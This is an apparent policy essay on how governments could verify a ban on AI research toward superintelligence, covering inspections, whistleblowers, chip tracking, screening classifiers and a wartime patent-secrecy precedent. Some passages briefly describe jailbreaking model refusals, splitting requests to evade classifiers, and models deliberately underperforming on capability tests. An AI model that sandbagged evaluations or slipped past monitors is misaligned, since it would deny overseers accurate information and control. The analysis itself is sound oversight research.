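A government that bans research at home still has to convince other governments that the ban is real. Of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists for checking this, eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for stopping methods and capable models from spreading. Most have precedents in fields such as nuclear power and chemical weapons, but few have one in AI research.

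### Three kinds of violator

The hardest violator to catch is a large, secret state project to build superintelligence, with good security and perhaps a hidden data centre, because other governments may not know it exists. Signing an agreement is poor evidence that a state will comply with it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

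Known companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are extremely good at developing AI, but they generally obey the law and inspectors know where to find them. Academics and others with few resources might continue restricted research for ideological reasons. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come through a new paradigm.

These differences determine which checks are useful. Other countries have to find a secret project before they can examine it, so they depend on informants, spies and inspections. A known company can open its code and records to inspectors. Isolated researchers are mainly the responsibility of their own national agency, although some may publish results or organise events that anyone can follow.

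| Mechanism | Mainly for | What it could reveal | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | Secret projects | Hidden laboratories, false declarations | Safe channels and protection | Ready |
| Interviews | Secret projects, known companies | Inconsistent accounts of recent work | Access to researchers and officials | Ready |
| Intelligence | Secret projects, isolated researchers | Hiring, chip rentals, communications | Capable national agencies | In use for other weapons |
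| Challenge inspection | Secret projects | Equipment and records at a suspected site | A credible lead and access | Precedent exists, but no country has used it |
| Resident auditors | Known companies | Work that differs from what the company declared | Expert staff | Normal in nuclear power |
| Automated code review | Known companies | New training methods | A reliable AI reviewer that sees all the code | Needs adaptation |
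| Registration of plans | Known companies, academics | Projects that might break the rules by accident | Clear rules and quick replies | Normal in medical research |
| Review of training code | Anyone using monitored chips | Methods that nobody has declared | The code for each monitored run | Needs development |
| Chip design and factory checks | Chip companies | Chips better than the rules allow | Help from a few suppliers | Depends on those suppliers |
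| Tests for capability gains | Known companies | Progress that approved work cannot explain | Access to models | Possible now, but unreliable |

The simplest mechanisms rely on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence as feasible in under a year, while most technical methods need years of development. They also note that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can already count the chips in a data centre, but chips that securely report their own location don't yet exist. In the early years, verification would therefore depend more on governments letting inspectors in than on new devices.

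### How many people matter

Checks on people are practical only if few people are capable of the forbidden work. The estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at leading companies comes from counting names. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors whom six developers credited on a major model:

| Model | People credited |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
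| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI did not publish comparable lists, so the team rounded the total up to 5,000 to allow for them and other companies. This method is rough because companies don't agree on who counts as a contributor, and because the three Chinese models account for only a fifth of the names.

The estimate that only a few hundred people are critical is less well supported. It relies mainly on a 2025 interview in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, put the number of people worth trusting with the budget for a frontier model at "sub-150". That is one employer's judgement about present methods, and a researcher with a new idea might not be on any list.

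Ten large chip companies together have about 896,000 employees, most of whom do no research. The estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic AI skills draws on the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a popular online course in machine learning. The world has about 47 million professional software developers.

The amount of work depends heavily on which group is interviewed. If 100 interviewers each saw two people a day, they could interview 5,000 researchers in five weeks. The 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take nearly a year and a half, and 10 million people would take about two centuries. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the relevant population. Even that may be too low for research outside the present paradigm, where a few people with ordinary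 computers might make the important discovery.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Big projects are hard to keep secret because so many people know about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. These counts exclude many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it that year is then 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. The chances would be lower if a state chose its staff for their loyalty.

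To make reporting safer, Article X of the November draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and their families. Secrecy clauses in their contracts would not bind them, retaliation would itself violate the agreement, and member states would offer asylum and help with travel. There are American precedents for this. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

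Scher would add financial rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft leaves rewards out because governments might object to foreigners paying their citizens to inform on them. The American scheme would also need changes, since a secret state laboratory would probably not pay a fine that could fund the reward. Member states could pay into a fund instead. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after investigators have independently confirmed a report, which would discourage false accusations.

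An anonymous website may not be enough for someone whose government watches their home and computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the foreign inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay the same length of time, so a visit would not identify an informant.

The CTB's duty to protect whistleblowers' identities conflicts with its duty to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would require the CTB to give Beijing the name of a Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese laboratory. The draft should exempt whistleblowers' identities from the duty to share.

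Interviews can help even if nobody intends to reveal anything, because people hiding a project have to tell consistent stories about how they spend their time. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention are already allowed to interview staff at the sites they visit. Article IX of the draft would have American and Chinese interviewers question people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The interviewee's own country would be allowed to supervise, to prevent misconduct. This would protect the interviewee from foreign bullying, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. It would be better to let the official watch for threats without hearing the answers, although governments would worry about losing secrets that way.

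Lie detectors would not solve the problem. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests screen people reliably. Scher's 28 mechanisms include research on better methods, which would be used to decide what to investigate further. Because of the potential for abuse, Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them.

### Intelligence and inspections

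The draft relies heavily on national intelligence services, and the CTB would have no spies of its own. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, or deliberately hide things from them. The wording comes from a Cold War missile treaty. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A disadvantage is that smaller countries would have to trust intelligence that the American and Chinese governments could share selectively.

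AI research would probably be harder to find than a weapons programme. Scher points out that only data centres and chips leave a noticeable physical trace, and many experiments need few chips. Agencies could also look for unusual hiring, payments for chip rental, and gaps in what known experts publish. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* in March 2026, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the world with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important.

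Chip production records give a rough limit on how many chips could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced are known. Investigators could probably trace most of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

If intelligence pointed to a particular site, a member could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the draft, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting country would both have to approve the inspection team. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

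The weak point is the council's consensus rule, which would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own laboratories, a power that Canada and France would not have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it, and the host has no right to refuse. The draft could adopt a similar rule, so that an inspection proceeded unless both council members objected. Even with a stronger right to inspect, countries may not use it, since none has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

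Inspectors could also choose sites at random, but that works much better against large networks than against small laboratories. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could host a hidden cluster of 16 chips. If a violator used 130 of them for one training run, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year for two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there were only one hidden cluster, 3,000 inspections a year over the same period would have about a 2.5% chance of finding it, and a research project might need no more than one. With a limit of 20 inspections a year, the CTB would have to depend on good leads.

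### Checks inside known organisations

Inspection is much easier when an organisation admits that it does related work. The draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations, including former AI developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A reactor's output is easier to measure than the novelty of an algorithm, so AI auditors would need to be good researchers. They would also see the trade secrets of companies in a rival country.

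Automated code review might reduce that problem. An AI system would check a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only what concerned the agreement, such as the presence of a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. To rely on such a system, inspectors would need evidence that it had been given all the relevant code, that nobody had manipulated its output, and that it could recognise a new method, which is harder than finding a familiar kind of bug. Scher nevertheless counts automated review among the best options for declared organisations, because people would have to look at the code only when the software found a problem.

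Registering research plans in advance is a less intrusive check. Ethics committees already do this for experiments on people, though slowly, and software could speed up routine cases. Registration would mainly prevent honest mistakes, because a registry contains only what researchers choose to put in it. Companies could also keep records of meetings, code changes and computer use for inspectors to request.

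Scher suggests making five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way or planned, much as American law requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts. The statements would be cheap and might make a manager hesitate, but Scher accepts that they would not stop a highly competent adversary.

If the list includes chip research, inspectors could get much of their information from a handful of suppliers. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA provide the software for designing chips. Manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung give designers the technical data they need to design for a particular factory, and can see a good deal of the finished design. Independent engineers could also take new chips apart to check whether performance had improved. Checking chips is easier than checking algorithms because a chip is a physical product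 that can be measured.

### Looking for the results of secret research

Some checks can reveal the effects of forbidden work rather than the work itself. Inspectors who compare the code of a monitored training run with the technique whitelist might find a method that a hidden laboratory developed. Scher considers these code reviews especially valuable because they could stop a secret project from using the world's biggest computers, even if nobody had found the laboratory. The reviews would not detect a model trained entirely on hidden chips.

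Training data would be harder to check than code. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer used, but these are not ready for use in an agreement. Even if they were, inspectors would still have to decide whether the data contained a forbidden improvement.

Monitoring could also extend to smaller experiments. Software would use a chip's power draw and memory use to estimate what kind of work it was doing, much as cloud companies look for customers who are secretly mining cryptocurrency. How well this worked would depend on the wording of the list. It is relatively manageable to tell training from ordinary use of a finished model, but much harder to tell a lawful training experiment from one that might "dramatically" reduce computation, and power readings would help little with that. A government that wants verifiable rules may therefore have to accept broader rules.

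Evaluators can test a model for unexplained capability gains without access to the developer's code. Such tests might be useful if countries refused to let inspectors into laboratories but allowed them to test models before release. The tests could also expose reviewers' mistakes. However, nobody can predict accurately how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, so evaluators would not know exactly how much improvement to expect. Lawful training on better-chosen data might also raise a model's score.

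### False alarms

All of these checks would sometimes lead to false accusations. Suppose software screens 100,000 research projects, of which 100 break the rules. It catches 90 of the violations and misses ten, and it wrongly flags 2% of the lawful projects, which is 1,998. About 96% of its alarms are therefore false.

If each alarm took an investigator a week, about 45 investigators could handle them all in a year. That many staff would be affordable, but nearly 2,000 research groups that had done nothing wrong would come under suspicion. Challenge inspections could not separate the violations from the false alarms, because twenty inspections of randomly chosen flagged projects would find, on average, fewer than one violation.

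A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. With the same accuracy, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 40 false ones, but missed violations would rise from 10 to 19. Two AI reviewers trained on similar data would probably share many mistakes, so it would be better to combine different methods, such as code review and interviews. The 90% figure is also optimistic when a state is trying to deceive inspectors, since most tests of such software would use honest examples.

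False alarms between rival countries could be dangerous as well as unfair. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb AI facilities on "credible evidence" of work towards ASI. An automated alarm alone should never count as credible evidence.

### How long monitoring could sustain an agreement

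Monitoring that deters cheating at first may later become too expensive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Its test case is Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the country behind starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. At first it gets 81% of its progress by absorbing what the leader already knows, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months because it has more computing power, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The longer it waits, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme,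 even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

Gan then gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because its average value is then no higher than the 2.5 from complying.

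If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires *m* = 0.383/*w*, so halving the available time doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. They will therefore support at most 0.056 findings a month, which reaches 32% only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. After month 18.9, the leader has less time than that.

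| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

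Safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. Gan assumes that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the model, because by then too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, which the screening example shows is unrealistic. It may be too lenient as well, because a 32% chance of detection leaves a determined cheat with a 68% chance of success. A government that wanted a 90% chance of timely detection would need six times as much monitoring, and neither country in the model would pay for that much even at the start.

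The general result, that an agreement which lets computing power grow needs steadily better or cheaper monitoring, is more useful than the dates. The November draft partly addresses this by allowing the Executive Council to limit chip production. If computing power stopped growing in Gan's model, the leader would keep its full 12 months and the agreement could continue. Secret progress in algorithms would presumably shorten the time much as extra chips do. That is another reason to restrict research, but also a reason to expect trouble if the restrictions are hard to verify.

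### Surveillance and repression

Governments could use many of these tools against people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher warns of political repression, the suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of secret information. The risk varies a lot between tools. A whistleblower channel gives a government little new power over anybody, but software that records everything on a scientist's work computer gives it a great deal.

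The proposed safeguards mostly limit who can see what information. Automated tools could analyse records and pass on only signs of a violation. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Baker and colleagues would confine monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Monitoring is difficult to keep that narrow with a research list, because some restricted work needs little computing power.

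The proposed monitoring of individual researchers has become milder. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website suggested monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics or were working close to them. The November draft mentions only employment status. This change would spare perhaps thousands of people, accused of nothing, from having officials track their movements. Employment records would still show if many specialists left public work at about the same time, and could also identify people who needed a new career. An international centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not be tempted to sell their skills.

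However, dropping the word is a weak safeguard, because the measures in Article IX "are not limited to" those it names. The CTB could bring location tracking back without changing the text, so an explicit prohibition would be stronger.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants. Their comparison may justify having an agreement, but it doesn't justify every way of checking compliance. Governments could start with whistleblower protection and auditors, and leave out surveillance of researchers' devices.

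More openness might make some surveillance unnecessary. Plan A would make research transparent, and Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* discusses this idea. If laboratories published their work, foreign experts could look for dangerous developments without spying. But publication would also give every new method to secret projects, which is what a research list is supposed to prevent. A compromise would be to publish unrestricted research and show controlled research only to inspectors.

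## Applying the list when AI systems do the research

A research list works mainly by deterring people. Scher's guess about how far a ban would cut frontier research assumes that researchers fear prison and investors fear losses. If a model can propose an idea, write the code and run the experiment, a violator needs fewer willing experts. Scher expects most AI research to need only chips once models are good enough at this work.

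Scher and colleagues wanted the halt in their November 2025 draft to start before anyone built a system able to automate AI research, and they cited expert forecasts with median dates for such a system between 2028 and 2033. The draft limits training but lets people keep using existing models, which makes sense only if those models can't substantially advance research towards ASI. If a system able to automate AI research already existed, Scher and colleagues wrote, governments would have to control inference (the running of finished models) as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive.

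### How much research models already do

The draft's assumption has weakened within a year. Anthropic compared the next steps that its model Claude and a human researcher chose at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025, the month of the draft, and 64% by the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers this as one of three measurements for tracking AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and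 sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part on a six-level scale. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

An obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. The figure also describes who leads the work, not how fast it goes.

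METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure how much AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team compared growth in a combined benchmark score since October 2025 with growth over the previous 19 months. The score was growing 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

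*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains how uncertain this estimate is. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the result to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't properly check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

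The 80% figure is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more chips for experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration is below half, and limits on research computation would restrain automated researchers as well as human ones.

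A newer METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models. It measures task length by the hours a skilled person would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On a set of mostly software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best models. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Models did less well on ordinary work in a November test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for employees.

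The evidence suggests that the draft's assumption no longer holds for the best models inside a large laboratory, which has plenty of chips and experts to direct the models. Nobody has shown that a small group with a downloaded model and 16 chips would get nearly as much help.

It would be hard to write a rule that applied only once models sped up research by some stated amount. Anthropic's safety policy contains such a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic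 was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. A government using the same test would have had to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to 2 to justify new controls.

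### Banning listed research whoever or whatever does it

The simplest rule forbids listed research whether a person or a program does it, so it needs no thresholds. The November draft arguably does this already, since it requires governments to prohibit and prevent the research without mentioning who carries it out. But a court can't imprison a program, so national law would have to hold responsible either the person who gave the instructions or the company that ran the model.

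A person who directs an AI agent may not know that it has produced a listed result. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a medical program train faster. Overnight, the agent tries several hundred changes and finds one that would speed up training for almost any model. The engineer was not looking for a general advance and may not recognise it the next morning. The draft treats such cases as accidental discoveries to report, but with agents they could become routine. An agent can, however, keep a complete record of its work. The rules could require operators to preserve these records and check them for listed results, and punish only those who sought a banned result or ignored a warning.

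The British bill would explicitly ban automated AI research unless a person approves the objectives and methods before each important stage. Much of the work that Claude led under supervision might therefore fall outside the ban.

Developers could also train models to refuse listed research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of this and other measures. A measure rated "high" faces no remaining technological hurdle, and one rated "low" has no working prototype.

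| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Model specifications (developers' rules for a model's behaviour) that prohibit research on algorithms | High |
| Limits on the public release of models | High |
| Access for selected users only | High |
| Definitions of dangerous ability levels | Medium |
| Software that monitors or restricts what chips do | Low |
| Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses | Low |
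| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

A measure with a high rating may still fail to stop a determined user. People can fairly easily write prompts that get round a model's refusals, and someone with a copy of the model can try to train the refusals away.

### Screening requests to models

A company that runs models for customers could screen the traffic with a classifier, a program that would check users' prompts, the model's answers and its commands to other software for signs of listed research. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses. Scher thinks they could add AI research with little difficulty, but would find it very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening was comprehensive.

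Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives an idea of the scale. According to IT之家, one system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 before they took effect and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a person.

Those systems screen for harmful actions, which are probably easier to recognise than listed research. A classifier would have to distinguish routine changes to a crop-disease model's training code from the beginnings of a general advance. Users could disguise a project's purpose or split it into requests that each looked harmless. A classifier that blocked anything doubtful would frustrate many ordinary programmers.

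Screening also depends on covering nearly every suitable cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips. A violator with a private cluster would not install the classifier.

### Allowing only approved models

Governments could instead control which models a monitored chip may run. They could ban specific models, allow any model below a certain size, or allow only models on an approved list. Banning specific models would affect the fewest users, but someone could alter a banned model slightly and present it as new. A size limit would be easy to state, but small models keep getting better. Scher thinks the difficulty of measuring a model's ability favours an approved list, since a regulator can rarely be sure that an unfamiliar model is unable to do restricted research.

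This list would govern which models people run, whereas the draft's technique whitelist governs how developers train them. To get a model approved, a developer might remove material about AI research from the training data, train the model to forget or refuse such work, or have evaluators confirm that the model fails at it. None of these methods is robust yet. Chips would also have to prove which model they were running, which is hard with proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is digital rights management (the software locks that companies put on films and music), which Scher notes has a poor track record.

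Many people would lose tools they use every day if the best current models are too good at AI research to be approved. MIRI's agreement is easier to accept because people would keep the AI they already have.

### Limiting how good models become at AI research

For new models, Scher suggests that an agreement might cap code at 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on benchmarks of AI research.

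The 5% rule is specific, which is an advantage, but it doesn't limit the amount or quality of the code. Each token takes about the same computation, so code could account for 5 × 10^22 FLOP of a 10^24 FLOP run. That is at least fifty times the computation behind Microsoft's phi-1, which solved half the problems on a programming test. A model could therefore learn to program quite well within the limit. Inspectors would also have to decide whether mathematics and papers describing algorithms count as code, and how to count programs that a model writes during reinforcement learning.

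The benchmark ceiling avoids these questions, but a test can only establish a minimum level of ability. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools, more time or further training. Scher would have evaluators retrain models to bring out hidden ability, but accepts that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. A ceiling would also make developers want low scores instead of high ones, and a model that recognised the test might do worse on purpose. Regulators could allow for underestimates by setting the ceiling far below the dangerous level, but this would also rule out more useful ability.

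Limiting the skills that models use for AI research could prevent a lot of useful work, because a model that can set up and debug an AI experiment can also repair a hospital's records system or analyse climate data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. A ceiling on this skill would slow automated AI research, but it would also take away a good way of catching mistakes in published science.

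Inspectors would probably also lose good tools for automated code review, because these need a model that can recognise a new training method, and such a model is likely to exceed the ceiling. An agreement could exempt a few reviewer models and keep them in secure facilities, but a secret project would then have a strong reason to steal them.

### Forethought's proposal

The research organisation Forethought would restrict AI systems' ability to do AI research and leave most other frontier development alone. It argues that automated AI research causes most of the other dangers. Once AI can fully automate this research, progress would probably become extremely fast, and systems that are easy to control would soon be replaced by a superintelligence that may not be. A small lead could also turn into a decisive advantage over rivals. If models could not do AI research, society would have more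 time to adapt to their other capabilities.

Forethought would give an international project a monopoly on training runs that are both above a FLOP threshold and aimed at automating AI research, chip design or other potentially catastrophic work, such as engineering pathogens. Other large runs could continue under one of two systems. The first would require companies to get permission and accept oversight. The second would require no permission but would make it illegal to create a large model that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Forethought considers the permission system more restrictive and the prohibition riskier.

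Governments would meanwhile encourage AI abilities that help people manage rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy systems that reached a certain standard. Companies would have less reason to oppose the rules if they could still make money from frontier AI, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race.

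A reader of the proposal pointed out that it would be difficult to define exactly which AI systems can meaningfully do AI research. Forethought's text already addresses this by comparing the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no statute can specify every form of it. Training runs above the threshold would be so expensive that only a handful of companies would need monitoring, and by breaking the rule they would risk severe penalties for a modest gain.

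The comparison is only partly convincing, because a court can punish fraud and order repayment but can't undo the copying of a model. Useful abilities may also be hard to separate from dangerous ones, since a system that is superhuman at forecasting and policy analysis would need much of the reasoning ability of a good researcher. Forethought acknowledges that third parties might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work, and that the problem might be too hard to solve. The proposal would suit a government that wants to slow automated research while keeping the benefits of frontier AI. It would not satisfy MIRI, because large general-purpose training would continue and the international project could still build the most dangerous systems.

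### Watching models and watching people

Scher thinks automation makes verification harder in one way and easier in another. Automated researchers are much harder to find than human ones, because anybody can copy a model and small models can run on consumer hardware. Interviews and lists of known experts therefore become less useful. Whistleblowing also becomes less likely, because fewer people know about each project. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, a project with five people and many AI agents has only about a 5% chance of being reported that year.

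Once inspectors know where a model runs, however, they can monitor it more closely than they could a person, because, as Scher notes, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections. They could record everything the model does while it works and have software review all the records, without intruding on anyone's private life.

This advantage is clearest when agents work inside a company. People may ask a public chatbot about an illness or a legal dispute, so screening the model means reading private messages. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by letting software do the first check and seeing only what it flagged. A secret state project would not submit to screening at all, so monitoring models works best where the organisation is already known and does little to find hidden ones.

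### Models that people have already released

A company can add screening to a model that stays on its own servers, or switch the model off. It can do neither once it publishes the model's weights (its parameters). Barnett classes the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one.

The parameters of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 1.28 terabytes in total, just enough to hold one of the largest open models. The draft allows a cluster of that size to go undeclared. Lowering the limit to eight chips would reduce the memory to 640 gigabytes, but a user could probably still fit the model by storing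 each parameter with fewer digits.

A company could not prove that it had deleted a model, even one it had never published. Ordinary training produces copies across many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and the company could have hidden one before inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The model could also be stolen, and Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state.

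The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, so delay makes the problem worse. At the rate of progress Kinniment and colleagues measured, a model seven months behind the leaders could handle tasks that take a skilled person roughly seven hours, while the leaders could handle 27-hour tasks. If the trend continued, anyone could download a model capable of those 27-hour tasks seven months later.

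Governments could limit further releases before they agree on anything else, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technological obstacle to doing so. The limits would prevent academics and small companies from freely studying and adapting the newest models. Governments could still forbid people to use models already in circulation for listed research, but on small private clusters they would have to enforce the ban mostly through informants and intelligence. The shortage of chips for experiments might then restrain violators more than the list would.

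## What earlier restrictions on research achieved and cost

No government has tried a research ban like the one MIRI proposes, so the best evidence on how one might work comes from restrictions in other fields. Researchers have measured the effects of a few of these restrictions against a comparison group. The only evidence on the rest is the historical record, which rarely shows what scientists would have done without the restriction.

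### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and lifted nearly all of them in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this sudden end to study the orders' effects.

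The wartime secrecy orders seem to have kept patented inventions secret. Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and traced their use in later patents and Google-scanned books. Until 1945, stems from secret patents followed the same trend as the rest. Their use then jumped as the orders ended. In the books, stems from patents that officials had considered making secret but left public showed no such jump.

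Secrecy also held back later inventions. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 could stay secret for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents from each year with public ones of the same type and age. Outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years after the original, and it then faded, which suggests secrecy delayed this work without preventing it.

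Some firms turned away from fields in which their patent applications had been made secret. A firm with all of its wartime applications in a field made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none made secret, and the gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms reacted much more strongly, while firms with government research contracts showed no clear change. Gross can't be sure whether firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. The overall effect on invention is also unknown, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

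An order to keep a discovery secret can slow people who would have built on it, which is encouraging for attempts to restrict AI research. But the government's own contractors carried on, and a halt to AI research would have to stop them too. Wartime inventors also had patriotic reasons to obey and could not post their results on the internet.

### Rules for dangerous pathogens

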